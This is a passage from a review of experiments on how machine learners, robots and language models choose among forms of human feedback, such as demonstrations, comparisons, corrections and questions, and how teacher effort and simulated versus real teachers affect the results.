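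The learner has to know why the teacher chose a form of feedback to interpret her choice correctly. Suppose she is holding the off switch and would have to cross the room to correct the robot. The walk lowers the value of a correction by 1, so a correction is now worth −2 if lava is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. She would switch the robot off 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so after she does, the robot should put the probability that lava is harmful at 0.66. A robot that ignores the effort of walking would still put it at 0.88. If she always uses whatever is nearest, her choice is no evidence and the probability should be 0.50. Jeon and colleagues mention that the model could include the teacher's effort, but their experiments don't include it.

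A simulated teacher chose between switching the learner off and correcting it in a small grid where the position of the lava varied. One learner used only the feedback itself, and the other also considered the form that the teacher had passed over. The second learner had lower regret, meaning it lost less reward by acting on what it had learned. Its advantage grew as β₀ rose, and the two did equally well when β₀ was zero.

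In another experiment, the learner had the wrong value of β₀. Averaged over 50 reward functions, this did little damage when the teacher chose her form with at least moderate care, but a lot when she chose at random and the learner assumed she had a reason. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the learner should ignore the meta-choice if the teacher seems bad at choosing. In the lava example, a robot that wrongly ignores the meta-choice stays at 50% and misses a clue, while one that wrongly relies on it becomes 88% sure for no reason.

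Neither experiment shows who should choose the form, because the simulated teacher chose it in both. A fair test would compare a learner that picks the form by information gain with one that lets the teacher choose and draws inferences from her choice.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the learner's choice separately. Their learner had to recover a reward function over three colours in grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares. They used four worlds for teaching and four for testing. For each of its ten requests, the learner could ask for a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to leave fewer candidate reward functions. The simulated teacher never made a mistake. Across 50 reward functions, the learner did best on average by starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons. Its final regret was lower than that of a learner limited to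 demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer requests than one limited to comparisons.

This is the same order as in the email example, but for a different reason. The experiment put no penalty on either form, so a demonstration counted the same as a comparison. The selection rule also slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by the average number of candidates that would remain, but scored comparisons by the number that would remain after the less helpful of the two answers. Penalising time would probably have made the learner switch sooner.

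A designer can fix this order in advance, as in an earlier method called DemPref, which always takes three demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a learner could do better by choosing the form itself. The learner could ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction, or approval or rejection. For each request, it worked out the best question in each form and then asked the one with the highest information gain.

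The learner could make 20 requests in each of four simulated tasks: recovering a hidden list of eight numbers, controlling a moving system, landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza. When every form of feedback had the same cost, the learner asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons in three of the tasks, with a few more demonstrations in the landing task. In the number task, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 requests and then switched to comparisons.

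On average it learned better than DemPref and learners restricted to a single form. Its lead was clearest when all 20 requests started from the same position. A second demonstration from the same position is nearly a copy of the first, so DemPref wasted two of its three demonstrations, and a learner restricted to demonstrations wasted almost all of its own.

These results support flexible selection less than they seem to. In three of the four tasks, the learner mostly asked for one demonstration and then comparisons, a simple rule a designer could have written in advance. Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't test that fixed rule, so we can't tell whether the learner benefited from choosing as it went along or from asking for fewer demonstrations than DemPref. The number task is better evidence for letting the learner choose, because the right moment to switch varied from run to run.

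### Charging for the teacher's effort

Fitzgerald and colleagues also ran a version in which each form of feedback had a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for approval or rejection. The learner now asked for approval or rejection more often. It did so at the start when controlling the moving system, in the middle of the number task, and on and off throughout the landing. On average, it got closer to the true reward function than the other methods did for the same total cost.

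The learner divides its information gain by the logarithm of the cost, which removes most of the difference in cost between forms. A demonstration has a cost of 20 and an approval 5, a ratio of 4, but the ratio of their logarithms is only 1.86. If a demonstration would give 2 bits and an approval 0.8, dividing by the costs themselves gives 0.10 and 0.16, so the learner should ask for approval. Dividing by their natural logarithms instead gives 0.67 and 0.50, so it asks for the demonstration.

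The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If the costs were written as 200 and 50, a demonstration's cost would count as only 1.35 times an approval's. Without the logarithm, the ratio would be four in any unit. Fitzgerald and colleagues offer the costs only as an example of how the method could account for effort, and they didn't time anyone to get them.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) did time people in *Beyond Labels*. Their learner has to tell words with positive connotations from words with negative ones. It can ask the teacher to label a single word, to pick the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers recruited people online to answer the two kinds of list question and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, had times from 83 people for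 picking and 63 for ranking. They then ran the learning with simulated teachers, whose opinion of each word varied as much as real people's ratings of it had.

A ranking of four words has 120 possible answers, so it can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label. The learner needed far fewer rankings to reach 75% accuracy, but multiplying by the time per question changes the order:

| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
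|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word took more than twice as many questions as ranking but slightly less time overall.

Each extra word in a list added 0.63 seconds to a picking question and 4.41 seconds to a ranking question. Picking gave the most bits per second with three-word lists, although longer lists gave more bits per question. Ranking kept improving up to ten words, the longest list that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues considered. Ranking ten words was the best question overall and reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labels.

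But when they put different response times into the same calculation, the best question became a choice between two words. A new screen layout or a less patient group of teachers could change response times that much. The calculation also isn't exact. It predicts that ranking beats picking at every list length, but picking is slightly ahead in the table for lists of four.

They also found that the amount of information in one kind of question relative to another stayed about the same throughout learning, which weakens the case for letting the learner choose. If that holds, the best form at the start stays the best, and a designer can measure it once and fix it for everyone. In the grid worlds of Jeon and colleagues, a fixed form did worse because demonstrations quickly lost their value. The results may differ because labels, picks and rankings all convey the same sort of information about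 words, while the first demonstration conveys a lot and later ones repeat it.

### Six forms, ten thousand times each

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz and colleagues simulated more forms of feedback in larger tasks. Their ten environments were mostly walking or swimming robots, plus a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each of six forms of feedback, they trained a separate reward model, trained an agent to score well on that model, and measured the agent's performance by the true reward.

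Four of the forms were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The fifth was a description, which gives a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions. For the email assistant, a description might be "a joke in a reply to a customer is bad". The sixth compared two such groups.

The two descriptive forms generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Comparisons, the standard form for language models, did no better than several of the others. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons. A moderate number of errors sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

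These results don't show that people should describe more. The simulation grouped the situations into 10,000 clusters and gave the learner the average true reward of each one. Nobody could do that by hand, and an ordinary sentence is much vaguer. Some of the advantage may also come from the fact that a description applied to a single moment, while a rating applied to a clip of up to 50 steps, and the learner had to work out which steps were responsible for it.

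The experiment also did not account for effort, because each form got 10,000 pieces of feedback. At ten seconds per comparison and a minute per demonstration, as in the email example, the comparisons would take about 28 hours and the demonstrations about 167.

They also found that a reward model that agreed closely with the true reward function didn't reliably produce a better agent. In a task with a four-legged robot, the reward models agreed well with the true function, but the agents were mediocre. In a task with a humanoid robot, agreement was low, but the agents did nearly as well as the experts that had supplied the demonstrations. This is a problem for information gain, because Jeon and colleagues' formula counts every bit the learner gains about the reward function equally, whether or not it helps the agent do better. The email assistant could gain many bits about how its user would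 write to a bank she never contacts without improving the drafts it writes for her.

Using all the forms together didn't guarantee an improvement either. When Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, the result matched the best single form for one running robot but did no better than the average single form for a walking one. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen forms did better than all six, so choosing is worthwhile. But the forms were fixed before training, so the study doesn't show whether a learner could have chosen them during training.

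### A learner that expects some refusals

The rules so far assume that the teacher answers in whatever form the learner requests. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, allow her not to. Their robot can already do its job and has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Each side effect is either mild or severe. The robot first picks the situations to ask about, favouring groups of situations in which earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. Then it picks the form *f* with the highest value of

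ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*) · *C*(*f*)) + √(log *t* / *n*(*f*)).

Here ψ(*f*) is the probability that the teacher will answer in form *f*, and is unrelated to the ψ in Jeon and colleagues' formula. *C*(*f*) is the cost to her of answering in that form. The last term, where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n*(*f*) is the number in which she used that form, makes the robot try forms it has rarely received.

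*V*(*f*) measures the gap that remains between the teacher's labels and the robot's predictions after the robot has trained on those labels, although Anand and Saisubramanian call it information gain. The rule divides by *V*(*f*), so the robot prefers forms whose feedback it has already fit. Jeon and colleagues' learner instead looks ahead to the answers it might get.

The robot could ask simulated teachers for approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, and their answers, when they gave them, were always accurate. When the robot used only one form, corrections taught it to avoid side effects with the least feedback. Demonstrations did worse, possibly because of how the robot interpreted them. If the teacher demonstrated a different action from the one the robot had planned, the robot labelled its own action unacceptable, even if both were safe.

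Using two forms usually helped, but the best order depended on the task. The robot learned faster with demonstrations before corrections when it had to push a box past hazards, but corrections before demonstrations worked better when it had to get past vases. Always putting demonstrations first, as DemPref does, would have been the worse choice for the vase task. This is some of the better evidence for choosing the form during learning, although the demonstrations here were single actions, whereas Jeon and colleagues used whole routes.

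In a journal paper with the same title, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) compared the adaptive robot with several alternatives in three simulated tasks. One alternative always asked for the form with the lowest cost, and another for the form that the teacher was most likely to give. The adaptive robot caused no more damage than any of them, but it was overcautious in at least one task. Its average cost for crossing a city was 64.8, compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew every side effect from the start and 36.1 for one that ignored them all.

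Asking for the form the teacher is most likely to give is the closest these simulations come to comparing her choice with the learner's, but it isn't very close. The simulated teacher's preferences were fixed probabilities, unrelated to the situation or to what she knew about it. They can't represent a real user, who might prefer to edit when a draft is nearly right and to explain when the assistant has misunderstood her. A refused request also uses up part of the robot's budget without teaching it anything. By the logic of the meta-choice, a refusal to correct a route could mean that no correction would help.

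### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Simulated teachers usually answer according to the same kind of formula the learner uses to interpret the answers. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the learner gained from the meta-choice, though the simulated teacher had picked the form of feedback by exactly the rule the learner assumed. The experiment shows how much information the choice could carry, but not whether people follow that rule.

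Real teachers get tired, but a simulated teacher's error rate usually stays constant. Suppose the email user picks the wrong draft 10% of the time at first and 20% after an hour. The information from each comparison then falls from 0.53 bits to 0.28, and a learner still set to the 10% error rate will keep requesting comparisons and give the answers too much weight. If she also slows down from ten seconds to 15, comparisons yield 1.1 bits per minute, about a third of the starting rate. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used real response times, but they averaged them for each kind of question, and they mention that their model leaves out fatigue.

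Mistakes also do more harm in some forms than in others. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave their learner the same value of β, 20, for all four forms, and a simulated teacher that always gave the best answer it could find. They point out that an imperfect demonstration is usually still a decent example, while a mistaken thumbs up is the opposite of what the teacher meant. A learner that assumes all forms are equally reliable will therefore overrate the form in which a mistake does the most harm. Their learner asked for more approvals and rejections when it took costs into account, so this error would have grown.

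A person can also misunderstand what her feedback means to the learner. Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulated teacher approved any behaviour that scored above a fixed threshold. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people instead rewarded and punished a learner relative to how well they expected it to do. The user might give a mediocre draft a thumbs up because last week's drafts were worse, and a month later reject a better one. The assistant would find these ratings contradictory if it assumed a fixed threshold, although she had judged both drafts against her expectations. Simulated teachers also judge only by features the learner can represent, so these tests leave out cases where a person wants something the learner can't represent.

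Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues replaced the simulated teachers with 30 people, aged 18 to 72, who taught a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a glass vase with the toy counted as mild damage and hitting it with the box as severe. People could approve an action on a screen, pick the safer of two actions, correct the arm by pushing it, or guide it through a safe movement. The robot had learned their preferences among these forms beforehand.

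Each person taught the robot under four conditions. In the first, the robot used the adaptive rule to choose both the situations and the form of feedback. In the second, it used the rule to choose the form but picked the situations at random. In the third, it always asked for demonstrations. In the fourth, it chose the form using an older method that estimates how reliable the person is with each one. The researchers conclude that the adaptive method was practical and effective and sped up learning. The study compares letting the learner choose the form with having the designer choose it, with real people as teachers. It had no condition in which the person chose whether to push the arm or press a button.

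## Timed experiments with people teaching classifiers and robots

People sometimes give a wrong label without noticing when they answer a program's questions, and they often stop too soon when they pick their own examples. Most simulated teachers make neither mistake. Suh and colleagues measured both in an experiment to test their bounds on mixed-initiative teaching.

### Teaching a robot what to pay for a car

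The researchers recruited 481 people online to teach a virtual robot assistant which car prices to accept. In the threshold task, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000 and the person could pay at most $19,000. In the range task, prices ran from $500 to $1,500 and the person wanted a car costing between $1,260 and $1,360. People could only tell the robot whether a particular price was acceptable. They knew the robot had to learn a single limit or a single range, and the instructions asked them to use as few examples as possible.

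Some people only answered the robot's questions, while others picked every price themselves and decided when to stop. In the mixed-initiative groups, a person could give up to two examples of a threshold or four of a range, and the robot then asked about whatever the examples hadn't established.

When the robot asked all the questions, it needed 14 labels to find the threshold and 26 to find the range. It used 14 of those 26 to reach its first acceptable price. With mixed initiative, the averages fell to 6.6 and 13.1. Half of the people in the threshold task gave the two perfect examples, and the other half needed about 11 labels. In the range task, 12 of 31 people gave the four perfect examples, and the rest needed about 19 labels. So even people who did not give the perfect examples usually saved the robot some questions.

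People who led the whole lesson did much worse. In the threshold task, 39.5% stopped before their examples had determined the target, as did 59.5% in the range task. Others gave more examples than they needed. Of the 20 people who opened with the two perfect examples of the threshold, eight then added more, and one person in a pilot run of the range task entered every acceptable price. Mixed initiative prevents both mistakes because the robot decides when the lesson ends.

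Many of these people misunderstood how the robot learned. Some thought it needed a typical example, so they added a price from the middle of the range. Others taught it a lowest acceptable price in the threshold task, although that task had none. Even a person who chose sensible examples wrote, "I really hope the robot understands ranges."

In the range task, people labelled 17.3 prices a minute when the robot picked them and 2.8 when they picked their own. The two groups took similar times overall, 63 seconds and 56.5 seconds, because the robot asked for many more labels. The sixfold difference in speed is only approximate, because the figures don't quite agree (26 labels in 63 seconds is nearly 25 a minute, not 17.3). Counting labels instead of time would have made answering the robot's questions look like several times as much work. Only 15 of the 37 people who picked their own prices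 managed to teach the range, so the two arrangements weren't equally good despite the similar times. Suh and colleagues don't give a time for mixed initiative, which had the best results.

### The people left out of the averages

All these figures exclude anyone who mislabelled even one price, because the theory assumes correct labels. Suh and colleagues dropped 13 people from the threshold task and 46 from the range task. In the range task, that left 20 people who answered the robot's questions, 37 who picked their own prices and 31 in the mixed group.

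They don't say how many people started in each group, but if the 481 people were divided evenly among the 12 groups, each had about 40. In that case, about half of those who answered the robot's questions about the range got at least one wrong. This is plausible given the error rates, which were 4% for prices the robot asked about and 2.2% for prices people entered themselves. At those rates, a person has a 35% chance of getting all 26 answers right and a 91% chance of getting all four of her own examples right.

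Since a single wrong answer rules out the correct target, it makes sense to count the excluded people as failures. Assuming 40 people in each group, the results are:

| Task | Who picks the prices | Mislabelled a price | Stopped too soon | Taught the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Robot | 3 | 0 | 37 |
| Threshold | Person | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| Threshold | Person, then robot | 2 | 0 | 38 |
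| Range | Robot | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Range | Person | 3 | 22 | 15 |
| Range | Person, then robot | 9 | 0 | 31 |

Mixed initiative looks better on this count than in the published averages, where everyone in both the mixed and the robot-led groups succeeds. In the range task it now leads clearly, 31 to 20, because shorter lessons leave less room for error. The robot-led group's advantage over the person-led group shrinks. With the excluded people left out, each correctly taught range took about 63 seconds of teaching when the robot picked the prices and 139 when the person did. If the excluded people are included and took as long as everyone else, the figures are about 126 and 151.

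Some of these mistakes would be easy to fix. Several people knew they had entered a wrong label, and Suh and colleagues suggest displaying past labels so that people can correct them. Better instructions might also help people who lead. When Suh and colleagues showed people perfect examples for a different price range, more of them gave perfect examples for their own range, and a tutorial with short quizzes worked even better.

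### Telling people how to teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested instructions more thoroughly, in four online experiments with 280 people. In the first, people taught a virtual robot to recognise a kind of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a mouth turned down, and none of its other features mattered. Half of the people got no advice on how to teach, but could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. The other half got a recipe:

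1. Show the robot one angry face.
2. Reverse every feature that doesn't matter, and show it the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show it the result, which isn't an angry face.
4. Change that feature back, and repeat step 3 for each of the other features that matter.

If *r* features matter, this takes *r* + 2 examples, the fewest possible, or *r* + 1 if every feature matters. After that many examples, the robot could classify 82% of all faces on average with the recipe and 39% without it. It answered "Not sure" about the rest rather than misclassifying them, because the rules it still considered possible gave different answers. The recipe also shortened the lessons.

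The recipe raised the number of people who fully taught the concept from 17 of 80 to 41 of 80, but 39 still failed with it in front of them. Only 17 followed it perfectly, though 57 said they had no trouble with it, so many made mistakes they didn't notice. Most complaints were about the later steps, where people lost track of which features they had already switched.

A recipe like this also requires knowing exactly how the robot narrows down its rules. The other experiments replaced the recipe with a rule of thumb, which was to make the positive examples as varied as possible and the negative ones near misses. In the second experiment, which used the same faces, the rule of thumb helped less than the recipe. When eight features mattered, people who used it took slightly longer than people given no advice, partly because they weren't sure when to stop.

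In the third experiment, people picked photographs to teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals. The rule of thumb made the program more accurate after five examples, but by the end of the lesson both groups had taught it almost perfectly. The group given the rule took less time and used fewer examples. They often picked one particular panda as a near miss, although the program compared only colours and their positions, and by that measure the panda was nothing like a polar bear. In the fourth experiment, people drew letters with a mouse to teach a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha. The rule of thumb made the final program more accurate and reduced the teaching time.

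These experiments show that people can learn to pick better examples, but they don't show that instructed people pick better than the learner would, because the learner never picked. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person give the two contrasting positive examples, which people usually managed, and that the robot then ask about one feature at a time. This takes no more examples than the full recipe and spares people the part they found hard to keep track of. It also has the person go first, as Suh and colleagues recommend.

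### When a robot should ask

A robot that asks questions also has to decide when to ask them. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz ran a pilot study in which a humanoid robot called Simon asked questions by pointing, looking and changing the colour of its ears. The pilot suggested that these questions could make teaching faster and more accurate, but the researchers thought people might dislike having the robot direct the lesson.

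*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) followed this up with 24 people. Each person taught Simon four concepts using paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. Simon asked no questions in one session and asked one after every label in another. In a third, it asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if at least 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing. In the last, it asked only when the person said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

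When Simon stayed silent, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much it had learned. Simon learned more accurately, and from fewer labels, whenever it could ask questions. The timing of the questions made no significant difference to how well it learned. Questions didn't significantly shorten the lessons, though, because people now tended to underestimate what Simon knew and went on teaching after it had finished learning.

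Everyone started with the silent session, so if practice improves teaching, the experiment exaggerates the benefit of questions. Each arrangement also used a different concept, and people found some concepts easier to teach than others. Comparisons among the three arrangements with questions are more trustworthy because the order of those three varied, but they still involved different concepts.

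People disagreed about how much they wanted Simon to lead. Some found constant questions easiest, and one said there was no need to think. Others felt bombarded, or thought they had become less important to the lesson. Given the choice, two-thirds preferred Simon to ask questions only on request rather than decide when to ask. But some people forgot to request questions, so they were again teaching a robot that asked nothing.

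People were free to ignore Simon's questions. Cakmak and colleagues expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when there were fewer, but they answered the largest share when Simon asked constantly. One reason is that Simon could only ask people to replace one of the two shapes on the table, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before it could ask a useful one. This happened more often in the two arrangements with fewer questions. Some people noticed the useless questions, tested Simon before answering, and declined to answer when it already knew. The researchers also suspect that people who had led from the start didn't want to give up their plan.

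### What each form of question costs

Simon's questions in that experiment all took one form. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed people as they answered three forms. Eighteen people first taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink, by moving its arm. Simon then asked them two questions about each skill. For the cereal, it performed a movement and asked whether it could pour like that, which is a request for approval or rejection. For the salt, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration. For the drink, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights, and people could answer in their own words. The average times in seconds were:

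| What Simon asked for | Simon asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| A demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| An answer about a feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

Giving a demonstration took the teacher seven times as long as giving an approval. But she has to watch Simon's movement before she can approve it, and with Simon's time included, a demonstration took only 1.8 times as long. Fitzgerald and colleagues had assumed four times the effort in their simulations. This ratio affects which form a learner should choose if it chooses by information gain. An approval gives at most one bit, so a demonstration that gives more than 1.8 bits would be a better use of this teacher's time. Under Fitzgerald and colleagues' assumption, it would have to give more than four bits.

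Questions about features were the quickest to answer on average, although five of the 18 people had trouble understanding at least one of them. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. Thirteen people thought feature questions were the smartest, while ten found requests for approval the easiest to answer, though the latter preference wasn't statistically significant.

The times may partly reflect the tasks, because the researchers always paired each form of question with the same skill. They also scripted the questions in advance, and Simon didn't learn from the answers, so the experiment shows how long each form took but not what the robot would have gained from it.

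To get ideas for what a robot should ask, Cakmak and Thomaz also put people in the robot's place. Twelve people each learned four tasks from two video demonstrations per task and could ask whatever they liked. They asked roughly 41 questions each, 82% of them about features, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Another 14% asked whether an action was right, and only 4% asked for a demonstration. They might have learned little from another demonstration, since they could replay the first two. The robots in earlier simulations also asked for few demonstrations after the first, though they had no way to ask about features.

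Questions about features can also help when people teach a program to sort text. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a system that asks people to label words as well as documents. A person might mark "superb" as a sign of a positive review instead of reading a whole review to label it positive. In his announcement of *DUALIST*, Settles reported that a few minutes of a person's effort often brought it to 90% of the best accuracy then achieved on a task. That figure is for the whole system, including how it selected questions and learned from unlabelled text, so it doesn't show how much the word labels contributed.

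### Experts and novices

The best arrangement can also depend on who is teaching. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed two linguists as they labelled the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One natively spoke a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The other had never worked on it and used a dictionary.

The linguists labelled clauses presented in their original order, at random, or by the program's uncertainty about their labels. The program also suggested labels for half of the clauses. Each linguist worked through all six combinations in every round, so that growing experience wouldn't favour any one combination. Over 56 rounds, each labelled 3,360 clauses.

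The expert taught the program most efficiently when it picked the clauses it was least certain about, and its suggestions hardly helped her. The novice did best with randomly chosen clauses and the program's suggestions. The clauses the program picked were probably hard for a beginner too, whereas the suggestions helped him with what he didn't know. Working through a text in order with no suggestions, the usual practice in language documentation, was by far the worst arrangement.

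Counting word parts instead of time would have wrongly suggested that the novice linguist's best arrangement beat the expert working on clauses chosen by uncertainty. Measured in hours, the expert was clearly ahead. With random clauses and suggestions, the novice needed about six hours to overtake the expert working through the text unaided, and 35 hours to catch up with the expert's best arrangement.

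Counting labeled items instead of measuring time can also overstate the benefit of active learning. In Baldridge and Palmer's simulations, picking clauses by uncertainty reduced errors by 7.9% compared with random selection when effort was measured in clauses, but by only 4.6% when it was measured in word parts, because the uncertain clauses were longer. Their word parts were also harder to label, so the time saved would have been even smaller.

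The experiment had only one expert and one novice, so it can't separate the effects of expertise from those of personal habits. It does show that a program that selects questions only by its own uncertainty can select poorly. The suggestions are also one of the few cases in these experiments where the form of feedback changed, in this case from labelling to checking and correcting. That change helped one person much more than the other, although the designers had decided in advance which clauses would come with suggestions.

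### Taking over from a robot

When a robot acts under a person's supervision, either the person or the robot has to decide when the person takes control. A person making that decision has to keep watching, while a robot has to detect when it needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes the usual ways for a robot to do this. In one, several versions of the robot's program each propose an action, and the robot calls for help when the proposals differ widely. Engineers often have to tune these methods for each task or decide beforehand how often the robot should call. Some methods that let people decide when to take over add to their work by also asking them to rate the robot's behaviour or assign weights to it.

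In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and their 24 sessions produced about 200,000 time steps. To judge each action, the researchers trained a separate program on the same tasks and used it to estimate how likely the robot was to succeed from any position.

People usually took over from the robot after its chances of success had stalled or fallen over the preceding steps, whereas many simulated teachers step in as soon as it picks a bad action. The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The researchers built a simulated teacher that steps in after such a stall, and six learning methods ranked in the same order with it as with real people. Simulated teachers that reacted to single bad actions, or stepped in at random,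 matched the human ranking less well.

A takeover therefore indicates that the robot has made no progress for a while, not that its last action was wrong. A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain may ask at different moments from those when a person would step in. If it confidently keeps pushing a drawer that should be pulled, for example, a person would see that it was stuck and take over, but the robot would not ask for help.

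People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations of the same tasks. When people stepped in, the actions they chose were typically no better than those the robot's fully trained program chose in the same positions. Teegavarapu and colleagues think people often had a different solution in mind, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A correction that fits the person's plan can be a poor move in the robot's. They therefore designed their learner to treat corrections as suggestions to explore instead of actions to copy, and it succeeded 10 to 50% more often than competing methods.

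In *MILE* (2025), too, people could take over from a real robot arm whenever they liked and were not told how often to do so. Most of them rated the resulting robot's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. Neither experiment shows whether people would have taught better, or with less effort, if the robot had asked them to take over.

Such a comparison would have to count the time people spend watching. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, people were in control for about 40,000 of the 200,000 time steps, so they spent about four-fifths of the time watching. A measure based only on corrections would miss most of their effort. A person who can do something else until the robot calls, however, needs time to work out what has gone wrong. Suppose she corrects a robot for 12 minutes of every hour. If she decides when to step in, she has to watch for the rest of the hour, so she spends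 all 60 minutes on the robot. If the robot calls her 20 times and she needs 30 seconds each time to work out what has happened, she spends 22 minutes. If it calls her 100 times for the same 12 minutes of corrections, she needs 62 minutes, and she still misses every failure the robot doesn't detect.

### Comparing arrangements at equal effort

Sporring argues that for a fair comparison, the researcher has to state the outcome, the cases on which it will be tested, the unit of effort, what the teacher may do and how much training the learner gets. Only the arrangement under study should differ. People must teach under each arrangement, because what the system shows them affects how they respond, so replaying corrections from one arrangement isn't a substitute for testing the other. The researcher should record the feedback people gave and the cases they looked at but left alone.

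Checking a case can take time even when people change nothing. In one study that Sporring cites, people needed about four seconds to look at an outline and decide that it needed no clicks. A count of clicks would put that effort at zero. The learning algorithm also affects how long teaching takes. Ten people painted examples in a program called Crayons to train a computer to find skin in photographs. They reached the required accuracy in three to four minutes with one algorithm and in more than ten with another. The algorithm that finished sooner took longer for each update, but it generalised better from what people had painted. A threefold difference could easily hide the effect of who picked the examples.

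Sporring also shows that results can depend on how realistically teachers are simulated. Researchers used 475,544 real clicks to build a simulation of where people click when they correct an outline. To reach the same accuracy, image-editing programs needed about 5 to 29% more of these simulated clicks than of the usual ones.

One study in his review did compare two forms of feedback for equal time. It used RootPainter, a program that learns to outline objects in images, such as plant roots. In one arrangement, people marked mistakes in the program's outlines, which is correction. In the other, they labelled whole images themselves, which is closer to demonstration. The researchers then used each trained program to take measurements from new images and compared these with measurements from human outlines. Agreement averaged 0.80 after correction and 0.75 after full labelling, on a scale where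 1 is perfect.

The difference wasn't statistically significant and was smaller than the standard error of the second figure, 0.07. The two people doing the labelling also wrote the study, and they always did the corrections first, so full labelling could have benefited from practice or suffered from tiredness. Sporring concludes that the comparison shows neither that correction is better nor that the two are equally good.

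Of these experiments, the RootPainter study and the one that compared three kinds of question for Simon come closest to testing the form of feedback, but neither is a full test. The RootPainter study measured what the program learned, but from only two people. The experiment with Simon timed 18 people, and the robot learned nothing from their answers. The researchers assigned the form in both, and in Anand and colleagues' user study the robot or the researchers chose it.

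Experiments on who picks the cases can't show who should pick the form of feedback, because the two choices require different knowledge. People did badly at teaching car prices and cartoon faces because they didn't know how the learner worked, or lost track of what they had already shown it. The learner has that information, which is a good reason to let it pick the cases. To choose a form, a teacher has to know whether she can put what she wants into words, or whether showing the learner would be quicker. She may be a poor judge of that too, but none of these experiments let teachers choose the form.

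## Experiments with people instructing language models

When the learner is a language model, its designer doesn't have to settle on one form of feedback in advance. The model can ask about anything in ordinary words and interpret the reply. An email assistant might ask, "Do you want to apologise when you reschedule a meeting?" The user can say yes, or answer with a rule, such as "only to clients". She can also mention something the assistant never asked about. The wording of a question influences the form of her feedback, but she can still answer in another form.

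This freedom makes it harder to work out the best question. Jeon and colleagues calculate information gain by averaging over every answer the teacher might give, but nobody can list every possible sentence. Researchers therefore either prompt the model to choose an informative question or train it on which questions turned out to help. The model can also predict fairly well what most people want before it asks anything, so a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the model does.

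### Five minutes of questions or five minutes of writing

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether people convey more by answering a model's questions or by writing their own instructions. They call the questioning approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The goal is to minimise the average, over users, of

α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)),

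where *s* is what the person has told the model and *C* is what it cost her in time and mental effort. *A* measures how far the model's decisions, *f̂*(*s*), differ from her own, *f*. The weights α and β set how much each part matters. Li and colleagues didn't have to choose the weights, because they gave everyone the same five minutes and compared the results.

Each of the 388 participants had one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. Some answered questions from OpenAI's GPT-4, which, depending on the group, made up borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples. A program drew the examples at random for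 one group and picked them to cover a wide range of topics for the other.

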